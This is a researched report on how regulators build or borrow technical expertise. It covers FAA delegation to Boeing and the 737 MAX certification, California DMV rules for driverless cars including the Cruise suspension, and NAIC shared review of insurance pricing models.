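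On the 747-400, FAA engineers delegated work on some systems because they did not understand them, although delegation was supposed to free FAA staff to study what was new and risky. They delegated to Boeing's DERs all approval of the flight management system, which runs navigation and monitors other systems, and key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes. Downer notes that delegation was highest in the branches responsible for advanced computer systems and lowest in familiar fields such as aircraft structures.

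Training did little to close the gap. Only one of the 12 engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles had attended a software course in three years. Staff also left quickly. In 1987, 58% of the engineers in Seattle's systems branch had at least six years of FAA certification experience, but by April 1993 only about 17% did. FAA officials blamed the lack of a technical career path, which meant that engineers who wanted a promotion had to move to another part of the agency or leave. Boeing officials complained that they had to educate a new group of FAA staff on each project.

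The FAA had a small group of senior experts, the National Resource Specialists, but it had identified a need for 23 and filled only 8 posts. Nobody had to consult them. One specialist learned from an industry contact that Boeing's design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices that keep cracks in the fuselage from growing to an unsafe size. After the specialist intervened, Boeing reviewed its testing.

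Two years later, McDermott's *Is The FAA Up To The Job* (1995) described other signs of dependence in the 777's certification. A federal limit on file storage had led the FAA to leave most test data with manufacturers, so its inspectors had to ask for it. When the agency wanted to audit software it considered critical, Boeing's chief engineer on the program objected that this could cause delay. Neither side would say how the dispute ended.

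### What the FAA did in response

The FAA acted on all three of GAO's main recommendations. In 1995 and 1996 it issued guidance on which tasks its own staff had to perform, how to supervise DERs and when to involve specialists. It concluded that it needed 18 specialists and had hired two more by July 1996. It also wrote a training plan for each technical discipline and added courses. GAO then marked the recommendations as implemented.

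The plan to close the gap that GAO identified in 1993 was progress on paper, but the gap remained. Downer cites a 2004 GAO review of the training records of 90 certification engineers, which found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken courses in management and human relations instead.

### The case for delegation

Delegation survived these reviews for good reasons, one of which is scale. The government would need an engineering staff something like Boeing's to examine every drawing, and it would have to recruit from the same small pool. The Cato Institute's *Does Self-Regulation Sufficiently Protect Consumers* similarly argues that it would be hard to staff an agency to second-guess every design decision. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too.

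DERs also know things that an outsider can't easily learn, such as which calculations for a braking system depend on shaky assumptions and which colleagues cut corners. The 1980 committee thought several things would limit conflicts of interest, including engineers' concern for their professional reputations and the manufacturer's own need for a safe product. That need is stronger in aviation than in most industries, because crashes are public and passengers can avoid an aircraft with a bad reputation. After a series of DC-10 accidents, airlines around the world cancelled options to buy the aircraft.

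The strongest evidence for delegation is the safety record. GAO examined 122 accidents between 1983 and 1992 that destroyed an airliner and had an officially identified cause. Design, system or structural failures caused 16, and flight crew errors caused 84. The 747-400, with 95% of its certification work delegated, had not had such an accident. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in the whole period.

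A system that relied heavily on delegation could produce very safe aircraft. But the safety record doesn't show how much the FAA's part of the checking added, and GAO considered that contribution unclear. GAO attributed most of the safety to the manufacturers' expertise and commitment. If GAO was right, the safety record depends on manufacturers staying careful, and the regulator matters most when a manufacturer stops being careful.

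### Judging the people instead of the aircraft

Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues for delegation on the grounds that the FAA would lack the necessary knowledge even with unlimited staff.

The argument starts from the fact that technical rules need interpretation. To certify an engine, for example, testers fire birds into it from a cannon while it runs at high speed. The birds must hit the engine's most vulnerable point, but engineers have to work out where that is, and it can change with the bird's weight and speed and the shape of the fan blades. The FAA chose a test speed of 200 knots because it believed higher speeds would stress the blades less, which the pilots' union disputed. Someone has to settle many such questions for each engine, and an aircraft has many other systems.

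Downer argues that good answers require tacit knowledge, the kind that people gain by working with something and can't fully write down. The manufacturer's engineers have this knowledge, but the public has no reason to trust them, since the manufacturer pays them. The FAA is independent but lacks the knowledge, so it judges the engineers. FAA staff spend years negotiating with them and hear who is careful, who is honest and which designs worry the engineers' colleagues, so they can decide whose word to accept. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation.

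A British defence official quoted in the paper similarly described getting a feel for the good and bad parts of an organisation. In 1998 the National Research Council advised the FAA to focus on the competence and integrity of design organisations instead of looking for problems in particular designs.

If Downer is right, a regulator without deep technical knowledge can still do useful work, provided it chooses its delegates carefully, stays close enough to know their reputations, and hears from them when something is wrong. Downer doesn't claim that this is foolproof, and warns that market pressure may affect how much risk a manufacturer accepts.

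### Delegating to the company

In 2005 the FAA changed how it selected its delegates, and the new program, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), took full effect in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA grants authority to a company, which runs an internal unit of employees who make findings for the FAA. At Boeing these employees were called authorized representatives.

The FAA planned to supervise the company's procedures, leave well-understood or low-risk designs to the unit, and keep new or safety-critical items for its own staff. But the change gave companies more control over who did the checking. A former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, criticised it in an article carried by Skift (2013). The former chairman wrote that the FAA had picked its own designees for decades, but qualifying manufacturers could now choose their own employees. Industry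 members also made up the committee that had helped develop the process, according to the article.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a test of this system. Boeing added larger engines to a design the FAA had first certified in 1967, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing wrote the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down before both crashes.

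The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is harsh, but it relies heavily on internal documents and interviews. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the agency approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The committee then compared what people inside Boeing knew about MCAS with what reached the FAA:

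| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew of this told the agency |
| June 2013 | Staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | An authorized representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
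| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed | Hours later, officials who did not know of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | An authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | The representative did not inform the agency |

Not all of these failures to disclose broke a rule. Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

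The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded more narrowly in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in old designs. The agency had relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, so MCAS got little attention, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The inspector general also found that the same Boeing engineer sometimes designed an item and then approved it for the FAA, according to Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*.

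The FAA's failure therefore went beyond weak expertise. The House committee found that FAA offices handling different parts of the certification did not share information, and that managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, as they did over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. More specialists would not have helped much if managers would not back them. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 54% of those in the certification service thought the agency did not delegate appropriately.

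The FAA also reacted slowly after the first crash. It estimated in a risk analysis that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots about the hazard but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing later improperly influenced FAA simulator trials of pilots' reactions during the tests to return the aircraft to service.

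### What the crashes mean for Downer's argument

The 737 MAX case supports part of Downer's account. An agency that judges people needs to choose them and know them, and ODA weakened the FAA's ability to do either. Downer's 2009 paper describes a system in which the FAA chose the designees, but delegation to companies took full effect that same year.

The representatives on the MAX were competent engineers. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, and the concerns raised in 2016 anticipated what happened in both crashes. If the FAA had judged these people by their skill, it would have been right to trust them. But the knowledge stayed inside the company, where speaking up was risky and nobody had to tell the regulator. Second-order regulation therefore needs a duty to report and protection for people who report, as well as good judgement of character.

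Downer also overstates how hard it is for regulators to judge technology directly. The bird-strike test may require tacit knowledge, but an engineer told that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly would not need years at Boeing to see the danger. The FAA specialist who asked about crack stoppers and the staff who objected to the 787's lightning protection were judging the designs rather than the people who made them. The 1980 committee found the FAA and the companies more evenly matched in flight testing, where FAA pilots flew the aircraft themselves. An agency can't examine everything, but it can keep enough expertise to examine the few items where a mistake would kill people. To choose those items, it needs full information about what is new.

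### The 2020 law and its progress

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It kept delegation but changed its terms in several ways:

- The FAA must approve each new member of an aircraft manufacturer's ODA unit, which restores some of the control it gave up in 2005.
- Manufacturers of large airliners must disclose systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail.
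- For critical design features of airliners, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings.
- Companies face larger fines for putting pressure on unit members.

The disclosure duty most directly addresses what went wrong on the MAX, because a representative no longer decides whether to mention a system like MCAS. The limit on delegation helps only if FAA staff can evaluate claims about how pilots will react, and the law cannot create that expertise by itself.

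The FAA has carried out much of the law but had not finished as of 2026. In 2024 it finalised a rule requiring manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. According to FAA testimony, Congress has since extended several of the Act's provisions and added yearly training for unit members. The Congressional Research Service (2025) still listed the agency's progress on mandated changes as something Congress might want to examine. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists two as open. One is to update the rule on how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards. Boeing certified the MAX as a version of the 737 under that rule.

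Enforcement has been mixed. In early 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million over two cases that included pressure on unit members, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The pressure continued, and in September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member thought did not meet the standards. The member had refused, as members are supposed to do, and the FAA had learned of the pressure. Later that month the agency let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

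The law also has little bearing on factory mistakes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes the blowout to a simple, preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance. Closer review of the design would not have caught that error.

By 2026 Congress was also under pressure to speed up certification. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would overhaul approval of new kinds of aircraft, such as electric ones that take off vertically. The bill would clarify the delegation of routine tasks, according to a business aviation association whose view is reported in Blue Sky News' *NBAA praises legislation strengthening aviation certification*. That could free FAA staff for harder questions,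 provided they can tell which tasks are routine. This is more difficult with new kinds of aircraft, because the agency has less experience of how they fail.

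## How did state motor vehicle departments learn to regulate driverless cars?

State departments of motor vehicles (DMVs) started with far less technical knowledge than the FAA. They issue driving licences and keep vehicle and ownership records. In 2013 California's DMV had more than 170 field offices and almost 32 million registered vehicles. Its staff tested drivers and took licences away from dangerous ones, but they did not assess how cars were engineered. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them.

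A driverless car doesn't fit this division of labour, because the vehicle is also the driver. Because states decide who may drive, they also had to decide whether to allow software to do it.

Nevada acted first, in 2011, when its legislature told the state's DMV to write rules for autonomous vehicles. The rules were in force by early 2012. California followed that year with Senate Bill 1298, which gave its DMV until January 1, 2015 to adopt rules on insurance, testing permits and vehicle safety. Legislators added that they did not want to interrupt the testing that companies were already doing on the state's roads.

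NHTSA had no standards for automated driving, and in 2013 it said it was too early to write any. California therefore had to regulate a car technology before the federal government did, which the state had never done. SB 1298 required makers to certify that their autonomous technology met federal safety standards, although none existed for that technology.

### Borrowing knowledge

The department first sought out people who knew more than it did, forming a steering committee with the Highway Patrol, the state's transport, insurance and traffic safety agencies, and NHTSA. The committee was good at spotting where driverless cars would conflict with existing law. For example, California requires a driver who has been in a crash to stop and give a name and address, but an empty car has no driver to do this.

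The department contracted with Partners for Advanced Transportation Technology (PATH), a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, that had worked on vehicle automation for over 25 years. PATH gave engineering advice on what testing, performance and safety standards the rules might include. SB 1298 encouraged this kind of consultation.

Officials also visited the companies developing the cars, many of them in Silicon Valley, and held public workshops for carmakers, insurers, software firms and consumer groups. They learned that some companies wanted a car that would hand control back to a person when it got into difficulty, while others wanted one that needed no human driver, so the rules had to cover both.

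All of this gave the department good advice while it was drafting the rules, but did not give it staff who could evaluate a particular company's car once the rules took effect.

### The 2014 rules: a licensing system for tests

The department started with the easier half of its task. Its 2014 rules covered only testing with a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A company needed a permit, $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, a list of its test vehicles and a training programme for its test drivers. The rule text that Autoblog (2014) published before the rules took effect also required companies to log when and why drivers switched off the autonomous mode.

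Most of this work was familiar to the department, which already knew how to check an insurance certificate or a test driver's record. It did not evaluate the driving software and relied on the test driver to catch mistakes. This was a sensible way for an inexperienced agency to begin, because testing could continue while the department collected information.

The department could also enforce these rules with powers it already had. In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that cars that needed a human monitor were not autonomous. The DMV cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and within days Uber moved them to Arizona.

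### What the collision reports taught

Companies had to report every collision during testing. Karten's *California Department of Motor Vehicles*, an account of a 2019 seminar, reports 132 collisions since 2014. Nearly all were minor, and in most of them a conventional car hit the test car from behind. By June 2026 the total was 983, with no deaths. A DMV official told legislators that human drivers had rear-ended the test car in about 40% of these collisions and that 68% caused only minor damage, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026).

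These figures may be less reassuring than they look, because although the driver behind is usually at fault in a rear-end collision, a car that brakes hard for no good reason will also be hit from behind more often. NHTSA investigated Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, over complaints that its cars braked this way, and closed the case in 2024 after Cruise corrected its software. The department had noticed a pattern in one kind of report, so its 2026 rules require companies to report hard braking during tests, which could explain the pattern. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.

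### Why disengagement counts compare companies badly

The other main source of information was the disengagement report. A disengagement happens when the system detects its own failure, or when safety requires the test driver to take over. Every year companies reported how many miles their cars had driven themselves, how often the system had disengaged, and why. The DMV published the reports. In 2017 there were about 2,000 disengagements in about 500,000 miles, or about one every 250 miles.

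The reports were useful for tracking one company over time on similar roads, and officials learned how these systems fail by reading the stated causes. The reports were almost useless for ranking competitors, though journalists and companies also used them that way.

Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles on wide suburban roads and reports 10 disengagements, while another drives 100,000 miles in a crowded city centre and reports 200. The first looks 20 times better, but its cars might do far worse than the second company's in the city. The counts also depend on when companies tell their test drivers to take over. A cautious company raises its count by telling them to do so at the slightest doubt, while a company that wants a good score can tell them to wait, which is more dangerous. A company's count may also rise because its cars have improved enough to try harder streets.

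The California DMV at first wanted more data on disengagements, but companies opposed expanding the reporting. The department eventually agreed with them, writing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

Companies must now report only "system failures", which are malfunctions that keep the automated system from driving reliably and cause the test driver to take over. This excludes routine takeovers, but it may also exclude some important ones. If a driver takes over because the car is about to misjudge a cyclist, there is no obvious malfunction, so the company has to decide whether the event counts. The department needs someone who can tell when a company has made that decision wrongly.

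### The 2018 rules: removing the driver

With no one in the driver's seat, the department could no longer rely on a person to correct the software. *Self driving car california dmv regulations* (2017) recounts that the department's 2015 draft avoided this problem by requiring a licensed driver in every car, which would have ruled out Google's prototype without a steering wheel. The draft also required an outside organisation to test each vehicle's performance. In 2017 the department reversed its position on driverless cars, and the final rules, in force from April 2018, required no outside test. Karten mentions that the department and others debated that decision.

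Nevada had already tried a version of the idea in its 2012 rules, which let the state's DMV license an outside business as an "autonomous technology certification facility" to examine vehicles and certify that they had the required features. These included a device that recorded the seconds before a crash and a warning to the operator if the system failed. The manufacturer could also issue the certificate itself.

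Outside certification takes engineering work off the department, but the department must still decide which certifiers are competent. It also works best for features an inspector can see, such as a recorder, and in 2012 there was no agreed test for whether software drove safely. If the maker can sign the certificate itself, it has little reason to pay someone else to look for faults.

California's 2018 rules set conditions for operating driverless cars but mostly left the maker to judge how well they drove. The maker had to tell the department where and in what conditions its cars would drive, known as their operational design domain. It also had to notify local authorities, give the police a plan for dealing with the cars, and keep a communication link between the cars and a remote operator. The maker itself certified that the cars could drive without a person and obey traffic law.

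Groups on several sides questioned how the California DMV would judge permit applications. A coalition commenting on an earlier draft of the rules asked whether the DMV would evaluate the substance of a safety assessment or just check that the company had sent one (R Street Institute, *Coalition provides comments on California’s proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles*). The AAA motoring clubs told the DMV that its data and criteria for granting permits were unclear.

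Experience also exposed gaps in the rules. Companies had to report collisions to the DMV only while testing, so the requirement ended when a company received a deployment permit and began serving the public at scale. Companies kept reporting collisions anyway, and federal rules required them to report to NHTSA. But nobody had to tell the DMV when a driverless car stopped in traffic and could not continue. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the department learned of these incidents only from social media and news reports. San Francisco officials had been collecting emergency calls about them, and complained in January 2023 about cars that blocked lanes for minutes to hours.

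### Cruise: what the department saw and when

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, allowed Cruise to offer rides around the clock in San Francisco. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke Cruise's permit but could not impose anything milder, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

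On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit the pedestrian and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the car. According to the department's suspension order, the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked for the rest of the recording, which it received on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment.

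Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Lawyers the company hired to investigate later found that its staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not told officials about it. They also found that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the playback in some of the meetings with regulators.

The department suspended the service 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full recording. That was reasonably quick for a decision that closed a major company's driverless service in the state. It also took some courage, since the state had wanted to keep its lead in the technology. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

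The department's first attempt to judge a firm's evidence independently was poor, because it watched a presentation by the company it was investigating. Its staff could have asked for the complete recording and checked what the car did after it stopped, as any crash investigator would, without understanding neural networks. A regulator with a routine for securing raw data would probably have known about the dragging within a day or two. As with the 737 MAX, the company knew the crucial fact, and the regulator depended on someone else to mention it.

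An earlier, milder case shows the same limits. In October 2021 a driverless test car from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont. The DMV soon suspended the company's driverless permit, but NHTSA established the cause. A tiny rounding difference had caused the software to wrongly register the car's position as lost, so the system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV could tell that something was badly wrong and remove the cars from the road, but it relied on others to determine what had failed and whether the repair was good enough.

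The DMV has used that power in cases besides Cruise's. Its officials testified to three revocations and 14 suspensions since 2014, though the committee's paper counts only two actions against companies.

### The 2026 rules

The department published a new draft in August 2024 and adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026, after a workshop, a hearing and two rounds of changes. Many of the rules respond to earlier problems. The department can now limit a company's fleet, area or hours, or order it to put a person back in the car, without suspending the permit. It can demand information about an incident and act against a company that doesn't respond. Companies with testing or deployment permits must report collisions and stranded vehicles. The department also records the software version in each test car, which California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains would help it trace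 risks to a particular version.

Some of the new arrangements still depend heavily on the manufacturer. Police officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but they leave it in the car, and the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy. After the Cruise affair, it is odd to rely on a manufacturer to report its own cars' violations.

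The rules also set a minimum test mileage. A maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it may test without one, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the same minimum for each phase before commercial service. The minimum for heavy trucks is 500,000 miles per phase. The 2018 rules had no minimum mileage.

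### What 50,000 miles can show

Suppose a company completes its 50,000 miles without a crash. By the 3/T rule from the chapter on aircraft software, this shows with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. That is a weak result, because in 2011 American drivers had about 5.3 million police-reported crashes in roughly 2.95 trillion miles, or about one per 550,000 miles.

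| Miles driven with no crash | Crash rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one phase, light vehicles) | One per 17,000 miles |
| 100,000 (both phases, light vehicles) | One per 33,000 miles |
| 500,000 (one phase, heavy trucks) | One per 167,000 miles |
| 1.65 million | One per 550,000 miles, the average for human drivers |

A car that crashed ten times as often as the average human driver would still have about a 40% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash. Deaths happen about once per 90 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers.

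Even these figures overstate what the test can show. In the first phase a safety driver prevents some of the crashes, so the record reflects both the car and the driver. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies may change their software several times a day, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The Alliance, a carmakers' association, objected to fixed mileage requirements, arguing that a shuttle on a closed loop needs less testing than a taxi in a big city.

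The 50,000-mile minimum still stops a company from removing the driver after a few weeks of demonstrations, and that much driving will produce plenty of hard braking and system failures to study, even without a crash. But the minimum can't establish that a car is safe, so the department has to rely on something else.

### Who can judge the safety case?

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists the subjects that a driverless car maker's safety case must cover, from the testing process to cybersecurity and the handling of incidents. Officials must first confirm within ten business days that they have received all the documents, and then conduct a "substantive review". At least on paper, they must now do more than check that the documents are complete.

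A company might claim that its car reliably detects pedestrians at night, and support the claim in its safety case with 10,000 simulated encounters and some trials on a closed track. A reviewer with the right technical background would ask how the company chose the encounters, how many pedestrians the car missed, and whether the simulator reproduces what the cameras capture in the dark. A reviewer without that background might not know to ask these questions, and would have only a large number and a plausible explanation to judge by.

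The final rules require makers to describe their evidence but not to submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". This makes the evidence harder to check, because the department can ask for more only if its staff know what to ask for. An FAA engineer who samples a supplier's records can follow a requirement through to the test results, whereas a DMV reviewer starts from the company's summary of them. The department also recognised that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so the reviewer has no equivalent of DO-178, the aviation software standard, to check the summary against.

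The department has some expertise. Bernard Soriano, the deputy director who has led the programme, has a doctorate in engineering and once designed control systems for spacecraft. Miguel Acosta, the head of the autonomous vehicles branch, came from registration and field operations and has a degree in political science, according to a biography on Sched, a conference-programme site. That background is normal for running a permit office but doesn't prepare someone to evaluate a machine-learning system. The Highway Patrol reviews the companies' plans for dealing with emergency crews and contributed its knowledge of trucks.

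The Alliance told the department in 2024 that, without more staff with specific expertise, the department's ability to assess safety cases was "in question". Carmakers had a reason to say so, since they objected to submitting safety cases, but the point is right. The department partly conceded it in its rules, which allow officials to consult outside experts under confidentiality agreements. This resembles the PATH contract, but PATH advised on general rules, while these experts would have the harder job of judging whether one company's confidential argument holds. Because consultation is optional, either a specialist or a generalist could review a weak safety case.

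### Industry's part in the 2026 rules

The department made many changes to its draft after companies commented. It dropped requirements to report material changes to a safety case within ten days and to have individual permits for the remote staff who advise the cars. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, complained that the department had "accepted industry arguments" when it dropped an exterior light that would show emergency crews whether the system was on. The department also took its list of safety-case subjects from an industry consortium and many of its definitions from SAE International.

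The evidence that industry captured the department is mixed. The department was right to drop disengagement reports, regardless of who wanted this, and using established definitions saves an agency without engineers from inventing bad ones. The department also kept the safety cases, the minimum mileage and the new power to restrict fleets, over industry objections to the first two. Dropping the duty to update safety cases is more worrying, because software changes constantly and a safety case can soon be out of date. A department with more engineers might have defined which changes were material instead of dropping the requirement.

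### States that asked for less

Arizona took the opposite approach. In 2015 its governor ordered state agencies to support testing, and companies needed no special permit, so Uber could move its cars there after its dispute with California. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, while its safety driver was not watching the road. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, faster than California acted against Cruise. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the state's insufficient oversight of testing had contributed to the crash.

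It is less clear that California's rules would have prevented the crash. By then Uber had a California testing permit as well, and the application process had not revealed how badly the company supervised its test drivers. California would have had records of the tests and a permit it could withdraw, but generalists running a permit system may not discover a poor safety culture either.

Light regulation has had advantages. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless cars operate without a state permit if they had insurance and a recording device and could obey traffic law. Texas drew companies, while California, which banned heavy driverless trucks until 2026, lost considerable ground in trucking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, so states that collect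 no crash data themselves still have some to consult.

That data can't show which approach is safer. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but California has hosted much more of the testing, and the totals don't account for how many miles the cars drove in each state.

Texas has since moved closer to California's approach. A 2025 law requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas DMV before running commercial vehicles without a driver, though the DMV relies largely on the companies' own statements about their vehicles. Departments that start later can copy more from others than Nevada and California could. *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (Soriano, 2019) describes a working group of 20 representatives from American states and Canadian provinces, set up through the association of motor vehicle administrators. NHTSA paid the association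 to write a model policy that any state could adopt. A small department can take its permit forms and insurance rules from such a policy, but it still needs someone who can evaluate a company's case that its vehicles are safe.

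## How do state insurance regulators share experts to review pricing models?

Since 2019, state insurance departments have been able to have insurers' pricing models reviewed by a shared team of specialists at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a non-profit organisation. Its 56 members represent the states, Washington, D.C. and five territories, according to Insurance Journal's *NAIC Says 2026 Priorities Include Disaster Preparedness, Responsible Tech Use* (2026). The NAIC (2025) describes the system in a draft *Model Review Manual*, which also reprints its white paper on how to review such models.

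States do most insurance regulation in the United States. Car and home insurers usually file their rates and supporting evidence with the insurance department of each state where they sell. State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate is too high for the risk, and an inadequate one is too low to pay the claims. A rate is unfairly discriminatory if customers who cost about the same to insure pay different prices without good reason. Some states also ban insurers from using particular characteristics, such as education or occupation, to set rates, even if those characteristics help predict claims.

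### What a pricing model does

Insurers once set prices by looking at one characteristic at a time, which can mislead them. Suppose a car insurer's average yearly claims per customer are as follows:

| | Ordinary car | Sports car |
|---|---|---|
| Older driver | $400 | $800 |
| Young driver | $600 | $1,200 |

Half of the young drivers have sports cars, compared with a tenth of the older drivers, so a young driver costs $900 on average and an older one $440. Young drivers cost 1.5 times as much as older drivers with the same car. An insurer that compares only ages would conclude that they cost about twice as much, because it would count the effect of their car choices as an effect of age.

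A generalised linear model (GLM) is a statistical formula that separates such effects by estimating them together. Most pricing models for car and home insurance are GLMs. A common form is:

ln(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁ × young + β₂ × sports

Here "young" equals 1 for a young driver and 0 for an older one, and "sports" equals 1 for a sports car and 0 otherwise. The logarithm is the model's "link function", which connects the sum on the right to the expected cost. With the figures above, the estimates are 0.405 for β₁ and 0.693 for β₂. Reversing the logarithm turns these into multipliers of about 1.5 (e^0.405) and 2 (e^0.693), which insurers call rating factors. A young driver with a sports car pays the base of $400 times 1.5 times 2, or $1,200, before the insurer adds expenses and profit.

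A department also has to consider how the change will affect customers. If the insurer used to charge every young driver the $900 average, the new model cuts the price by a third for half of them and raises it by a third for the other half. The white paper advises regulators to examine this "premium disruption" and how the insurer could explain it to the people affected.

The 1.5 may also be much less certain than it looks. The standard error of its coefficient, 0.405, measures the uncertainty in the estimate. If the standard error is 0.05, the 95% range for the rating factor is 1.36 to 1.65, and the insurer has good grounds for charging young drivers more. If only a handful of young drivers had made claims, the standard error might be 0.30 and the range 0.83 to 2.70, so young drivers might even be cheaper to insure. Both models would produce the same factor of 1.5, so an official who didn't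 know to ask for the standard error could not tell them apart.

Real models use many more variables, some from outside the insurer. They may also use the output of other models, such as a credit score bought from a vendor. If an insurer tries 100 irrelevant variables, about five will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the insurer chose its variables as well as which ones it kept.

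### Why states pooled the work

By 2020, regulators acknowledged in the white paper that many insurance departments had no actuaries of their own and little money to hire outside ones. Some also had to answer filings quickly, often within 30 days.

Insurers often file similar models in many states, so separate reviews also waste effort. If a model takes a specialist 40 hours to review and the insurer files it in 40 states, separate reviews take 1,600 hours. One shared review, plus four hours in each state to read it and apply local law, would take 200. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

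In April 2018 the NAIC's executive committee told its management to research what skills and staff the association would need to help states coordinate their reviews. Management recommended building expertise gradually. In 2019 the NAIC used its existing actuarial, legal and computing staff to draft an agreement with the states and create a confidential database. It worked out the review procedure with a consulting actuary.

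A state joins by signing the agreement, which costs nothing and doesn't oblige it to request any reviews. Some departments sign in case their own expert on models resigns. This helps with the last test of competence, because a department that loses its only specialist can still get a technical report while it looks for a replacement. But either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the state still needs someone who can use the report.

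### Following a model through review

Suppose a state receives the filing for the young-driver model. The process in the draft manual works like this:

1. The state's regulator searches the shared database to see whether someone has already reviewed the model.
2. If not, the regulator collects the supporting evidence from the insurer, using an NAIC checklist, and asks for a review.
3. NAIC staff reply within two business days with a date, and the regulator accepts it or withdraws the request.
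4. The staff read the filing through the states' electronic filing system and write a technical report.
5. The regulator decides what to ask the insurer. Regulators call these questions "objections", and they concern whether the filing complies with the law.
6. NAIC staff review the insurer's answers, aiming to finish within 30 days. If important questions remain, the state arranges a call with the insurer.
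7. The state decides what to do about the rates, and the report goes into the database for other participating states.

The sixth step matters because an insurer's first answer may sound convincing to a generalist. If the insurer replied that its data on young drivers were "statistically robust", a specialist would notice if the standard error was missing. The NAIC therefore reserves two extra slots to review the insurer's answers when it schedules the first report.

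Any number of regulators in a participating state can use a review in the database, and states can add their own reviews. But insurers revise their models, so a department has to know whether its filing contains the version that another state's report describes. NAIC staff used to write reports comparing versions, and now do so only if they have time within 30 days of the request. Otherwise, a department without specialists has to find the differences itself. Regulators also warn in the white paper that an earlier approval may no longer be justified, because laws change and later claims can contradict a model.

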